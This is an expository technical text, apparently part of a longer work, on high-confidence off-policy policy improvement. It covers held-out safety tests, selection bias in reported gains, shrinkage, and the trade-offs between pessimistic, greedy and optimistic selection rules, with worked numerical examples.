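| 5 | 9.50 | 9.61 |
| 10 | 21.91 | 22.63 |

With 100 independent candidates, the union bound usually gives the better result unless the candidates differ by several standard errors. The two-action log has only two candidates, and testing both on the whole log would be better still. The margin would be 1.96 standard errors, and "always A" would pass almost every time.

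The single test is much better when the search covers a huge number of overlapping policies. In the earlier example with 100 groups of users, the uniform bound subtracts 11.7 standard errors from an estimate that is 5.6 standard errors too high on average. This puts the bound about 6.1 standard errors below the true value on average, compared with 1.84 for the single test. The single test also works when a learning algorithm's search is too complicated for anyone to derive a uniform bound.

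### Experiments

Thomas and colleagues tested the procedure on a small grid, Mountain Car and an advertising simulator. They set δ to 0.05 and used an estimate of the initial policy's performance as the baseline.

On Mountain Car, the concentration inequality led to a better policy with 900 trajectories, or with 400 when cross-validation chose the mixture. With 50 trajectories, it never changed the policy. Student's t required less data, and the bootstrap required the least, leading to a better policy with as few as 50 trajectories. All three methods led to an optimal policy with 5,000 trajectories.

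A log of 50 trajectories leaves only 10 for the search and 40 for the test. With so few trajectories, the bootstrap can easily miss rare failures. So part of the difference between 50 and 900 trajectories is the extra data that a real guarantee requires.

In the thesis, Thomas repeated the grid experiment. Only the bootstrap with cross-validation changed the policy at 50 trajectories, but all the versions improved it at 700. With 700, cross-validation made the bootstrap's results slightly worse, probably because it restricted the search when there was already enough data.

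Bad policies rarely passed the test. On Mountain Car, the error rate was below 0.6% for every version, and there were no errors on the grid or in the advertising simulator. But the advertising results come from only ten trials, and a procedure that erred in a quarter of trials would have about a 6% chance of making no errors in ten. The initial policies also left plenty of room for improvement. The one on the grid had a return of 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, and even a lax test makes few errors when most candidates are better than the baseline.

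In a harder test, *CSPI-MT* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2024) simulated a treatment that was slightly harmful on average. The current policy treated nobody, and the alternatives treated everyone whose score was above some cut-off. The score was unrelated to who would benefit, so treating nobody was the best policy available. Choosing the cut-off with the highest estimated gain led to a worse policy more than 80% of the time. All the methods with a safety test kept this error rate below the level the user allowed.

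### When the baseline is an estimate

The estimate of the current policy's value usually comes from a finite log, so it also has error. Thomas and colleagues treated their estimate as exact, and Cho and colleagues criticize the method for ignoring this uncertainty.

The consequences depend on where the estimate comes from. Suppose the baseline comes from a separate log and is as noisy as the candidate's estimate. Under a normal approximation, a candidate marginally worse than the current policy then passes with probability

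1 − Φ(1.645/√2) ≈ 0.12,

instead of 0.05. If the current policy collected the test data and the baseline is its average reward there, the errors in the two estimates partly cancel. For one-step decisions with 0/1 rewards and two equally good policies, the variance of the difference is the variance of the candidate's weighted rewards minus the variance of the plain rewards. The error rate is then below 5%, so treating the baseline as exact only makes the test too strict.

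It is better to test the difference directly. When the behaviour policy is also the current policy, the analyst can compute

Dᵢ = wᵢrᵢ − rᵢ

for each record and check whether the lower bound on the average of D is above zero. With returns between 0 and 1, D is never below −1. Adding 1 to each difference therefore makes them all non-negative, so the bounds for non-negative returns apply.

In the two-action log, the behaviour policy has a value of 0.4975, so "always A" improves on it by 0.0025. On the 800 test records, the standard error is 0.019 for the value of "always A" but 0.0055 for the difference, because the two policies usually take the same action. Because the gain is so small, "always A" passes the difference test in only about 12% of logs. It would pass a test of its value alone in about 7%, even if the analyst knew the baseline exactly.

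Cho and colleagues reduce the noise further with a model of the outcomes. Their search also estimates each policy's probability of passing, instead of predicting yes or no, and chooses the policy for which that probability times the estimated gain is highest. On two synthetic problems with δ = 0.05, their method passed an improvement more than twice as often as the 2015 procedure with Student's t. On data from a French job-counselling experiment, it did so about 50% more often. They had already adapted the 2015 procedure to test differences, so the advantage must come from the less noisy estimates and the different search.

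Their version with a guaranteed bound never approved a policy, but it used Hoeffding's inequality instead of the much tighter one from 2015, so this result is only weak evidence about the original method.

### Testing a few candidates

A single candidate chosen on a fifth of the data is often a poor one, as in the two-action log. Cho and colleagues also developed a version that tests several cut-offs. It starts with the cut-off most likely to pass and adds others with higher estimated gains, as long as it predicts that they will all pass together.

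Testing more candidates requires a larger margin, but neighbouring cut-offs select nearly the same people for treatment, so the errors in their estimates are strongly correlated. Cho and colleagues simulate these correlated errors to find the margin, which is smaller than a union bound would give. If several candidates pass, Cho and colleagues choose the one with the highest estimate on the whole log. This is safe because the lower bounds hold for all the candidates at once. They recommend testing several candidates when the data are noisy and the score is only loosely related to who benefits.

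Sawarni, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Learning with Abstention*, look for candidates that change the current policy only where the evidence is clear. Their method can change some decisions completely and leave others alone, whereas mixing with the initial policy restricts every decision equally. The method uses half of the search data to find the policy with the highest estimate and collect others that do nearly as well. It turns each of these others into a policy that abstains wherever its decision differs from that of the highest-scoring policy. It then uses the second half of the search data to choose among the abstaining policies, with a small bonus for abstaining. The current policy is used wherever the chosen policy abstains.

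A larger bonus gives a more cautious candidate. Sawarni and colleagues tried five bonuses, tested each resulting policy with error probability δ/5, and returned the first that passed. Using δ/5 instead of δ raises the margin on the test set from 1.645 to 2.33 standard errors. In more than 2,000 simulated runs, the error rate stayed at or below 5%. With 1,000 records or more, the method found improvements more often than two versions of the 2015 procedure, and the improvements were larger. With 500 or fewer, it did worse than testing only the policy with the highest estimate.

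If the list of candidates is short and fixed in advance, the analyst doesn't need a search set. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) considers language models that write N answers and keep the one with the highest score. To choose N, the method computes lower bounds on the improvement over N = 1 that hold for all candidate values of N at once. It picks the N with the highest bound, or uses N = 1 if no bound is positive. The guarantee holds only in the limit of large samples.

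### Repeated rounds

After a new policy passes, it can collect more data, which may allow another improvement. Thomas and colleagues call this loop Daedalus. In each round, the best policy accepted so far collects a new batch of trajectories. Daedalus adds one fifth of the batch to the search set and the rest to the test set, then repeats the search and test. When it accepts a new policy, it empties the test set.

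Each round has an error probability of at most δ, but the chance of at least one error can grow with the number of rounds. The 2015 paper put the chance of accepting at least one bad policy over k rounds at no more than 2δ, however large k was. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this limit to kδ. With δ = 0.05, the limit is therefore 50% instead of 10% after ten rounds, and after 20 rounds there is no guarantee. The erratum left open whether the lower limit 1 − (1 − δ)ᵏ, which would be 40% after ten rounds, holds, because all the rounds share the search data.

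An analyst who wants a total error probability of δ can allow δ/2 in the first round, δ/4 in the second, δ/8 in the third and so on. Later rounds then have wider margins, so they need more data or larger improvements.

Emptying the test set throws away most of the data. A second version, Daedalus2, keeps all the data, so its test set grows with every round. Old test data can then affect the candidates they are later used to test, because the result of the first test determines which policy runs next, and that policy collects new data for the next search. Daedalus2 also uses the test data to predict which accepted policy is best.

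Thomas argued that the effect is small because a test influences later searches mainly through a single yes-or-no result, and recommended Daedalus2 for practical use. But the formal guarantee holds only until the policy first changes. The low error rates reported above suggest that reusing the data did little harm in those three tasks.

Collecting data in rounds also led to better policies. With 200 trajectories on Mountain Car and either Student's t or the bootstrap, a single run of the procedure reached an average return of about 0.6, while Daedalus2 reached between 0.7 and 0.86. Data collected with the improved policies were more informative about even better policies.

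Cohen, Yu and Wright (2018) point out in *Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement* that in such loops, the candidates most similar to the policy that collected the data pass the test most easily, because their estimates are the least noisy. The next batch then comes from a similar policy, and the search may never get far from where it started. They instead run several different policies that have passed the test and divide the data collection equally among them. This gives candidates in different directions more equal chances of passing. The method works best when there are many good policies that act differently, and its advantage shrinks as the policies approach the optimum.

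### Repeated splitting

The result of a single split depends on which records fall in each part. Suppose only two trajectories in a log show that a high reward is possible. If the analyst divides the log into random halves, both trajectories end up in the same half about half the time. The analyst then either can't find a policy that earns the high reward, because the search half has no example of it, or can't confirm that a policy earns it, because the evaluation half has none. With five independent splits, the chance that both trajectories end up in the same half every time is about 3%.

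In *Data-Efficient Pipeline for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Limited Data*, Nie, Flet-Berliac and colleagues (2022) use repeated splits to choose a learning algorithm and its settings. They train each combination of algorithm and settings on a random half of the log, estimate the resulting policy's value on the other half, and average the estimates over several splits. They then retrain the combination with the highest average on the entire log. They also construct a decision problem in which someone using a single split has a substantial chance of choosing the wrong algorithm, but would eventually choose the right one by averaging over more splits.

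Nie and colleagues compared up to 540 options on a simulator of sepsis treatment with 1,000 patients. The final policy had an average return of 6.75 with five splits and 2.40 with two, while the best available option reached 7.86. Ordinary cross-validation, which divides the log into parts that don't overlap, gave 0.74 with two parts and −1.92 with five. Choosing from a single split did worst, and choosing by the bootstrap's lower bound on a single evaluation set also did badly. They suggest the bound may have been too conservative. The differences were smaller with 5,000 patients.

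These results show that repeated splitting can find better policies when data are scarce, but the method gives no safety guarantee. Each average score measures an algorithm, not the policy that the algorithm produces from the whole log. Because that policy uses all the data, none are left to evaluate it, and Nie and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't accurately estimate its value. The winning average is also the highest of up to 540 noisy averages, so the optimizer's curse still applies.

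Repeating the safety test itself would be worse. If an analyst draws a new random split after each failure and stops at the first pass, the total error probability over five attempts at δ = 0.05 can be up to 25%.

The analyst can keep the guarantee by setting aside the test set first, doing all the splitting and retraining on the search set, and testing the final policy once. With 1,000 patients and the usual proportions, this leaves 200 for the search. Nie and colleagues found that most of the policies learned from a set of that size performed poorly.

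## Reporting how large the gain is

A safety test limits how often an analyst adopts a policy worse than the baseline, but whoever pays for the change will also want to know how much better the new policy is. The analyst could answer with any of three numbers:

- The estimate that won the selection, which is too high on average because of the optimizer's curse.
- An estimate from fresh data, which is unbiased as long as the analyst reports it however it turns out.
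- A lower confidence bound, which is a floor and not a forecast.

In the two-action logs where greedy selection picks "always B", B's estimated value averages 0.56. Estimates from a second log would average 0.45, B's true value. The current policy earns 0.4975, so the average estimate of 0.56 suggests a gain where there is none. With a 97.5% bound for each policy, an estimate of 0.56 gives a lower bound of 0.38, which is below 0.4975 and so does not support a claim of a gain.

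A lower bound is a poor forecast because it is meant to be low. For a policy fixed in advance, a 95% normal bound averages 1.645 standard errors below the true value. *Policy Learning with Confidence* (Chernozhukov, Lee and colleagues, 2025) applied lower-bound selection to eight US programs for adults over 25, measuring the benefit per dollar of net government spending. The program with the highest estimate, 1.39, had a standard error of 1.11 and a lower bound of −2.14. The rule instead put 97% of the budget into Medicaid for single adults, which had a lower estimate, 1.16, but a standard error of only 0.04. Almost all the rest went to job training. The lower bound for this allocation was 1.04, so a government could claim with 95% confidence a benefit of at least $1.04 per dollar. A forecast should be closer to $1.16, because selection cannot have inflated such a precise estimate by much.

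*Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) distinguishes the winning estimate's excess over the selected option's true value from its excess over the best option's true value. With greedy selection in the two-action log, these average 0.034 and 0.019, respectively. Someone forecasting what the adopted policy will earn needs to subtract the first, 0.034.

In simulated A/B tests, Berman and colleagues found that no correction was best for every purpose. The uncorrected estimate did best when the options were far apart. When the options were similar, the best method was cross-fitting, which takes turns selecting on some parts of the data and evaluating on others. The researchers warn that removing bias usually adds variance, which can make it harder to show that the winner beats the current option.

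### Inflation after a passed test

A fresh estimate becomes inflated again if the analyst reports it only when the policy passes. Suppose a candidate's true gain is 0.02 and the estimate of that gain on the test set has a standard error of 0.02. The candidate passes at the 5% level if the estimate is above 1.645 × 0.02 ≈ 0.033, which happens 26% of the time. The estimates that pass average

0.02 + 0.02 × φ(0.645) / (1 − Φ(0.645)) ≈ 0.045,

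where φ is the standard normal density. This is more than twice the true gain. In fact every passing estimate is too high here, because the threshold is itself above 0.02.

The inflation is worst when the test has little chance of detecting the gain:

| True gain | Chance of passing | Average estimate among passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 13% | 0.043 |
| 0.02 | 26% | 0.045 |
| 0.04 | 64% | 0.052 |
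| 0.06 | 91% | 0.063 |

van Zwet and Cator (2020), in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, prove this pattern for normal estimates and two-sided tests. The relative exaggeration always falls as the power, the chance that a real effect passes, rises. They also prove that a stricter test makes the exaggeration worse. With δ = 0.01, the estimates that pass in the example average 0.056.

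The lower bound is also less reliable among passes. If the true gain is 0.02, the bound is too high in 5% of all test sets. These test sets all pass, because a bound above 0.02 is also above zero. Only 26% of test sets pass, so the bound is too high in 0.05/0.26 ≈ 19% of passes. In general, for a candidate that is truly better, the error rate among passes is δ divided by the power. The 5% guarantee applies to the error rate over all tests, including those that end in "no solution found".

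An exaggerated gain can also make the next study too small. Van Zwet and Cator note that researchers often use estimates from small pilot studies to decide how large the main trial should be. The sample size needed to detect a gain is inversely proportional to the square of the gain, so a live trial planned for a gain of 0.045 would be about five times too small to detect a gain of 0.02 with the intended power.

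### More held-out data, or a correction for the selection

The simplest remedy is to set aside a second test set and use it only to estimate the gain of a policy that has passed. In the example, its estimates average 0.02, whether or not the policy passed by luck. But setting data aside can leave less for the test itself, which makes the test weaker. If the analyst divides the original test set in half, the chance of passing falls from 26% to 17%. Reporting every estimate, including those of policies that fail, also avoids the bias and needs no extra data. However, the bias returns if a manager looks only at the policies that went into use.

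An analyst can instead correct for the selection mathematically. Suppose the estimate is x and the threshold for passing was c. We look for the true gain μ at which x would be the median of the estimates that pass:

P(estimate > x | estimate > c, true gain μ) = 1/2.

The solution is equally likely to be too high or too low, even among passes. Replacing 1/2 with 0.05 gives a 95% lower bound that also holds among passes. With a standard error of 0.02 and a threshold of 0.033, the results are:

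| Estimate | Corrected estimate | Ordinary lower bound | Corrected lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.045 | 0.029 | 0.012 | −0.056 |
| 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.047 | 0.044 |

The correction hardly changes the lower bound when the estimate is far above the threshold. When the estimate is only just above it, the corrected bound is very low, because even a harmful policy that passed by chance would usually pass by a small margin.

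*Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2023) applies this idea to the highest of several estimates, with the runner-up's estimate as the threshold. The paper reconsiders JOBSTART, a trial of job training for high-school dropouts at 13 US sites. The San Jose site raised participants' earnings over two years by an estimated $6,500 or more. Twelve later sites tried to copy it, and their estimated effect averaged −$1,135. The paper concludes that the winner's curse alone cannot explain the failed replication. In simulations based on the trial, the highest estimate was too high nearly 90% of the time, and ordinary 95% intervals contained the true effect less than 82% of the time. But San Jose was so far ahead of the other sites that the correction changed its estimate by at most $3.

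The correction was much larger when Andrews and colleagues selected neighborhoods in 50 US regions by the estimated effect on children's adult incomes. The average estimated gain fell from 12.25 percentile points to 8.19, and the average width of the 95% intervals rose from 1.13 points to 21.46. They therefore recommend a hybrid method for most purposes. It first computes a simultaneous interval that contains the true value 99.5% of the time, then applies the correction assuming the true value lies inside that interval. The hybrid gave an average estimated gain of 10.27 points and an average interval width of 3.58 points.

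The hybrid method's intervals are narrower because its guarantee is weaker. They cover the winner's true value 95% of the time on average over all the options that might have won, whereas the conditional method's intervals achieve 95% coverage for each possible winner separately. Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* that a claim about drug A in particular, made because drug A won the trial, needs the conditional guarantee. The average guarantee may be enough for a claim about the winning treatment, whichever it is.

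Their own method keeps the conditional guarantee but adds some randomness to the selection, so the highest estimate usually wins but not always. A narrow win is then weaker evidence about the noise in the winner's estimate, so the intervals can be much shorter. In one simulation, the older conditional intervals were about six times as long as the new ones, and the randomized rule selected almost as well as always picking the highest estimate. Splitting the data in half gave similarly short intervals but selected noticeably worse options. In the JOBSTART simulations, Andrews and colleagues found that selecting on half the data lowered the selected site's true effect by more than a quarter.

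*Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) gives a simple way to see when conditioning helps. A candidate's p-value is the probability of an estimate at least as high as the one observed if the candidate were only as good as the baseline. With independent estimates, the conditional test confirms the winner at the 5% level if its p-value is less than 0.05 times the runner-up's. With ten candidates, the union bound requires the winner's p-value to be below 0.005. If the two smallest p-values are 0.001 and 0.01, the winner passes under the union bound but fails the conditional test. If they are 0.01 and 0.5, the winner fails under the union bound but passes the conditional test. Conditioning works best when the other candidates are clearly poor.

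These corrections require estimates that are approximately normally distributed and a selection rule that the analyst can describe. When a learning algorithm has searched a large class of policies, or a few very large weights dominate the estimates, a second test set is safer. Correcting the reported value also does not improve a bad policy, as Bastani and colleagues point out in their 2025 paper.

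### How many of the adopted policies are bad

A 5% chance of returning a bad policy does not mean that 5% of returned policies are bad. Suppose a firm runs 1,000 searches, and in 10% of them the candidate is truly better than the baseline. The test has 40% power for these candidates. The others are just below the baseline, so each passes with a probability of about 5%. The firm then adopts

100 × 0.40 = 40 better policies

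900 × 0.05 = 45 worse policies,

so 53% of the adopted policies are worse than the baseline, although every test worked as promised. If half the candidates had been better, only 11% of the adopted policies would have been worse.

The 45 wrong adoptions do little direct harm, since these policies are just below the baseline, but they make the reported gains misleading. With a standard error of 0.02, a candidate detected 40% of the time has a true gain of about 0.028. The 85 adopted policies then have an average estimated gain of 0.044 and an average true gain of 0.013.

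Candidates well below the baseline rarely pass. If the 900 worse candidates were each one standard error below it, only about four would pass. The share of bad policies among those that pass depends on how many candidates are better than the baseline, how many are nearly as good, and how powerful the test is. *Ranking by Lifts* (2024) reports simulated A/B tests in which 80% of the changes had no effect and up to half of the apparent improvements significant at the 5% level were false.

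A firm that doesn't know how many of its candidates are better can still use its own record to put an upper limit on the share of its passes that are false. *Significance level and positivity bias as causes for high rate of non-reproducible scientific results?* (2014) derives such a limit for scientific findings. At most a share δ of all searches should end in a false pass, so if a share r of searches pass, at most about δ/r of the passes are false. In the example, δ is 0.05 and 8.5% of searches pass, so the limit is 0.05/0.085 ≈ 59%. If 40% of a firm's searches passed, the limit would be about 12.5%.

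The false discovery rate is the expected share of errors among passes, and some procedures control it directly. *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* (2026) describes this as sensible when a firm makes many discoveries and an occasional false one has little effect overall. When each error has serious consequences, the paper recommends controlling the chance of making any error at all.

### Shrinkage

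The lower bound uses only the log. A Bayesian analyst also uses a prior, a distribution that describes how good policies of this kind tend to be. Suppose true values have a normal prior with mean m and standard deviation τ, and the estimate V̂ has a normal error with standard error σ. Given V̂, the log of the probability density of the true value V is, apart from a constant,

−(V − m)²/(2τ²) − (V̂ − V)²/(2σ²).

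This is a quadratic in V, so the posterior distribution is also normal, and its mean is where the expression is highest. Setting the derivative to zero gives

(m − V)/τ² + (V̂ − V)/σ² = 0,

and therefore

posterior mean = m + [τ²/(τ² + σ²)] (V̂ − m).

Shrinkage replaces each estimate by this posterior mean. A noisier estimate has a larger σ and moves further towards m.

Selection does not bias the posterior mean if the prior is right. Given the data, each candidate's expected true value equals its posterior mean. The choice depends only on the data, so this also holds for the chosen candidate, and the expected disappointment is zero. Choosing the highest posterior mean also gives the highest expected true value. Smith and Winkler call this kind of adjustment "disciplined skepticism". *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* discusses their explanation that ordinary estimates are unbiased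 given the true values, while posterior means are unbiased given the estimates. The second property matters here because the analyst knows the estimates but not the true values when choosing.

The same reasoning applies to a policy that has passed a test. Suppose true gains across many searches have mean 0 and standard deviation 0.02, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.02. Among the policies that pass, the estimates average 0.047 and the true gains average 0.023. Shrinkage halves each estimate, which gives the right average. The lower bounds average only 0.014.

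This works because each search has a new candidate with a new true gain. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with testing one change repeatedly and keeping only the experiments that pass. If that change has a true gain of 0.01, the passing estimates average 0.043, and halving them still leaves an average of 0.021. A Bayesian would then need to correct for the selection.

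Mudd and colleagues at Meta also tested shrinkage on 167 real experiments that had each been replicated. Shrinking all the estimates by a common rule reduced the average error by 12%. A version that lets the amount of shrinkage vary more between experiments, to guard against a wrong prior, reduced it by 21%. The unadjusted 90% intervals already had 92% coverage, so the study is good evidence that shrinkage improves estimates, but it does not show that shrinkage fixes unreliable intervals.

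### When the prior is wrong

Suppose an analyst has 100 independent candidates, each with a standard error of 0.02, and assumes that their true gains have mean 0 and standard deviation 0.02. The analyst either halves the highest estimate or subtracts 3.29 standard errors from it to get a lower bound that holds for all 100 candidates. Both methods choose the same candidate because the standard errors are equal. The table shows the averages for that candidate when the standard deviation of the true gains differs from the assumed 0.02.

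| Actual standard deviation | Highest estimate | Shrunken estimate | Lower bound | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.025 | −0.016 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.056 | 0.028 | −0.010 | 0.011 |
| 0.02 | 0.071 | 0.035 | 0.005 | 0.035 |
| 0.04 | 0.112 | 0.056 | 0.046 | 0.090 |

The shrunken estimate is right on average when the prior is right. If the candidates are more alike than the analyst assumed, the estimate is much too large, though still only half as large as the unadjusted one. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) suggests that this is the usual direction of error, because people who are unsure tend to choose a prior that is too wide. The lower bound is too low on average in every row, and it is too high in at most 5% of cases, whatever the true gains are.

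When standard errors are unequal, a wrong prior can also change which policy is selected. In the two-action log, suppose the analyst shrinks the two estimates separately, using a prior standard deviation of 0.03. "Always B" is then selected in about 1% of logs with a prior mean of 0.45, about 10% with 0.475, and about 39% with 0.50, compared with 30% under greedy selection. A prior mean of 0.50 is a natural choice because the current policy earns 0.4975. But B's estimate is so noisy that its posterior mean stays close to 0.50, so B is often selected when the well-measured A comes out slightly lower. Lower-bound selection picks B in only about 2% to 3.5% of logs because it penalizes policies with little data.

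These figures are for one fixed pair of policies. When performance is averaged over all the pairs that a correct prior describes, no rule does better than choosing the policy with the highest posterior mean. In *Bayesian Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Large Action Spaces*, Aouali, Brunel and colleagues (2024) measure average performance over many problems, so they select greedily, by posterior mean. They say that the choice between greedy and lower-bound selection depends on the performance measure.

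A firm with a long record of similar policies can estimate the prior from that record. The variance of past estimates is roughly τ² + σ², so subtracting the average squared standard error gives an estimate of τ². This approach, known as empirical Bayes, still depends on the shape of the prior. In the neighborhood study, Andrews and colleagues simulated the common version, which uses a normal prior. It reduced the winner's curse, but the coverage of its intervals ranged from 1% to just over 80% across the 50 regions. Coverage was lower on average where the normal shape fitted worse.

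### How far the bound removes the curse

A lower bound that allows for selection limits the probability of overstating the chosen policy's value, but it is still a biased estimate of that value. In the two-action log with a 97.5% normal bound for each policy, the reported bound averages 0.468 and the chosen policy's true value averages 0.499. The bound is therefore 0.031 too low on average, an error almost as large as that of the greedy estimate, which is 0.034 too high on average. However, the bound is too high in only about 4% of logs, compared with about 70% for the greedy estimate.

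The guarantee doesn't limit how far a bound can exceed the true value in the few logs where it does, and it weakens if the analyst reports only the policies that pass. Within those limits, a decision-maker can read the bound as the smallest gain that the data support. For planning a budget or a follow-up trial, the analyst should also report either an estimate from data not used in the search or the test, or a shrunken estimate with its prior.

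## What the caution costs and how to set it

Lower-bound selection and the safety test guard against adopting a policy that only looks good. But they also reject some policies that really are better, need more data before approving anything, and favour policies close to the behaviour policy.

### When the rarely tried action is better

In the two-action log so far, "always B" has been the worse policy. Suppose instead that B's true success rate is 0.60 and everything else stays the same. The standard error of B's estimate rises from 0.094 to

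√((0.60/0.05 − 0.60²) / 1,000) ≈ 0.108.

The estimated difference, B minus A, now averages 0.10 and has a standard error of 0.112. Greedy selection misses the better policy when this difference comes out negative, which has probability

Φ(−0.10/0.112) ≈ 0.19.

With 95% normal bounds, lower-bound selection picks B only if its lead exceeds 1.645 × (0.108 − 0.017) ≈ 0.150. That is more than B's real advantage, so the rule usually misses B:

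Φ((0.150 − 0.10)/0.112) ≈ 0.67.

With 97.5% bounds, which allow for there being two candidates, the figure is 76%.

The table shows how much value each rule loses on average compared with always choosing the better policy. It includes an optimistic rule that picks the highest *upper* confidence bound.

| Rule | Average loss if B is worth 0.45 | Average loss if B is worth 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest lower bound | 0.002 | 0.067 |
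| Highest estimate | 0.015 | 0.019 |
| Highest upper bound | 0.039 | 0.001 |

If these are the only two possibilities, greedy selection loses less on average than lower-bound selection whenever the probability that B is worth 0.60 is above about 22%. The analyst can't get that probability from the log, but the reason B is rare is evidence about it. If experienced staff tuned the behaviour policy for years and it still seldom takes B, B is probably worse. There is much less reason to think so if B is rare because somebody added it last month.

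In *Bayesian Regret Minimization in Offline Bandits*, Petrik, Tennenholtz and Ghavamzadeh (2023) argue against using lower bounds when the decision-maker has a prior and wants to limit regret, the gap in value between the best action and the chosen one. They prove that penalizing uncertainty can increase regret even in very simple problems, because an uncertain action may turn out to be very good.

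Suppose an analyst knows that A is worth 0.50 and, given the data, believes that B's value is normally distributed with mean 0.55 and standard deviation 0.10. B's lower bound is 0.39, so lower-bound selection picks A. With 95% probability, the regret from picking A is at most 0.21, while the regret from picking B is at most 0.11. Picking A is therefore worse even for someone who cares mainly about bad cases, as long as a missed gain counts as much as an equal loss. Someone who would have to answer for a drop in performance, but not for a missed improvement, could reasonably prefer A.

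### How much data a better policy needs to pass

Suppose the baseline is known to be exactly 0.50, B is worth 0.60, and the analyst wants "always B" to have an 80% chance of passing a safety test with δ = 0.05. Let s be the standard error on the test set. The policy passes if its estimate is above 0.50 + 1.645s. Its estimate is above 0.60 − 0.84s in 80% of logs, so the requirement is

0.60 − 0.84s ≥ 0.50 + 1.645s,

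which gives s ≤ 0.0402. The variance of a single weighted reward is 0.60/0.05 − 0.60² = 11.64, so the test set needs

n = 11.64 / 0.0402² ≈ 7,200 records.

If the analyst could run "always B" directly, the variance of a single reward would be only 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24, and about 150 users would be enough. The original log of 1,000 records leaves 800 for the test, which gives "always B" about a 21% chance of passing.

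The number of records needed depends partly on the choice of estimate and bound. The self-normalized estimate would need about 3,000 records, in which B would appear about 150 times. If the behaviour policy had taken each action half the time, the plain estimate would have needed about 520 records. The concentration inequality with a cut-off of 20 needs about 18,000 records, whereas Gaffke's bound needs no more records than the normal approximation does.

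Any method needs many records to detect a small gain. If B were worth 0.55, halving the gain, the test would need about 26,500 records instead of 7,200. Long sequences require even more records because they shrink the effective sample size.

### Three rules with nearly the same worst case

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, asked whether theory gives any reason to prefer pessimism. They considered a log with nᵢ records of action i and rules that choose the action with the highest

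average reward + α/√nᵢ.

A negative α gives lower-bound selection, zero gives greedy selection, and a positive α gives the optimistic rule. Provably, no rule can guarantee an average loss much smaller than 1/√n_min, where n_min is the number of records of the least recorded action. All three rules provably match this bound up to a logarithmic factor, provided α is not too large in either direction, so they are minimax optimal in the sense that no other rule has a much better worst case.

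The worst case depends on the least recorded action because that action could be slightly better or slightly worse than the others, and nobody can reliably tell which from the log. A rule that either avoids this action or seeks it out will therefore do badly in one of the two cases.

This standard is coarse. Over the two versions of the two-action log, the largest loss is 0.067 for lower-bound selection, more than three times the 0.019 for greedy selection, but the theorem's constants are too large to reflect this difference.

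Xiao and colleagues then proved that no rule does nearly as well as the best minimax-optimal rule in every individual problem. Their proof uses a pair of problems in which the two actions swap places. A rule that favours one action does very well in the problem where that action is better, and a rule that treats both actions alike cannot match it there. The ratio between the two rules' losses grows without limit as the log grows. But both losses shrink towards zero exponentially fast in these problems, so an analyst with plenty of data on both actions loses little with either rule.

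The choice of rule matters in practice when some actions have plenty of data and others have little. Lower-bound selection needs plenty of data on only one good action, while the optimistic rule needs it on every action worse than some good one, which is a harder condition to meet.

To compare the two, Xiao and colleagues supposed that a random m of the k actions are well recorded and each of the others has one record. The guarantee for lower-bound selection is then better than the guarantee for the optimistic rule with probability at least

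1 − m!(k − m)!/k!.

This is 50% with two actions, one of them well recorded, and 99.6% with ten actions, five of them well recorded. The calculation compares guarantees rather than actual losses, but simulations showed the same pattern. With two actions, the pessimistic and optimistic rules were each best in half the problems. As the number of actions grew, the pessimistic rule was best in nearly all of them. The calculation also assumes that the well-recorded actions are chosen at random, which may understate the case for pessimism, since a sensible behaviour policy takes good actions more often than bad ones.

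Xiao and colleagues also found a finer standard under which pessimism does perform better. They divide a rule's loss by the difficulty of estimating the best action's value, measured by the average error of a good estimator that already knows which action is best. For lower-bound selection, this ratio never exceeds a constant times the square root of the logarithm of the number of records. For greedy selection and the optimistic rule, it can become arbitrarily larger.

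For the two-action log, if we divide each loss in the table by the standard error of the better policy's estimate, the largest ratio is 0.62 for lower-bound selection, 0.92 for greedy selection and 2.4 for the optimistic rule. Lower-bound selection has the smallest worst-case loss on this scale, although it had the largest before scaling. Its loss of 0.067 when B is better counts for less because B's value was hard to estimate.

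That excuse is debatable, since the users who would have done better with B lose just as much either way. Xiao and colleagues describe the result only as a characterization of pessimism, which works well when the log has enough information to estimate the best policy's value.

### Experiments in which lower bounds rank badly

In *Offline Policy Selection under Uncertainty*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2020) consider a team that has many candidate policies but can run live trials of only a few. Their method, BayesDICE, uses the log to estimate a probability distribution for each candidate's value. They ranked the candidates in several ways, including by the mean of this distribution and by the mean plus or minus one standard deviation. When they compared the rankings with the true values, ranking by the mean minus one standard deviation almost always did worse than ranking by the mean or by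 the mean plus one standard deviation.

Differences between the candidate policies explain the apparent contradiction with the classification experiments, in which a self-normalized lower bound did much better than a point estimate. Yang and colleagues ranked five similar policies. In their two-action problem, the policies took the better action with probabilities from 0.75 to 0.95, so even the worst policy was fairly good. In the classification experiments, a bad choice could lose most of the reward, and the lower bound helped mainly by avoiding such choices.

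The pattern of widths also matters. All five policies mix the same two actions. If the better action is rare in the log, the best policy relies on it most and has the widest interval, so ranking by lower bounds pushes that policy down the list. The same problem arises in the version of the two-action log where B is worth 0.60. Loose intervals are a less likely explanation, because the BayesDICE intervals were narrow and contained the true value about as often as intended.

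The studies may differ most in how they measured success. Some of Yang and colleagues' measures scored the order of the best policies. Another, top-k regret, compared the best policy overall with the best of the k highest-ranked ones. Top-k regret suits a team choosing policies for a trial, because it can discard any that do badly.

Suppose a team has three candidate policies and can try two of them in a trial. Two are known to be worth 0.50 and 0.49, and the value of the third is normally distributed with mean 0.48 and standard deviation 0.10. If the team ranks them by lower bounds or by means, it tries the two known policies, and the better of them is worth 0.50. If it instead tries the first and third, the better of the two is worth 0.53 on average, because the third policy, despite having the lowest mean, is the only one that could turn out much better than 0.50.

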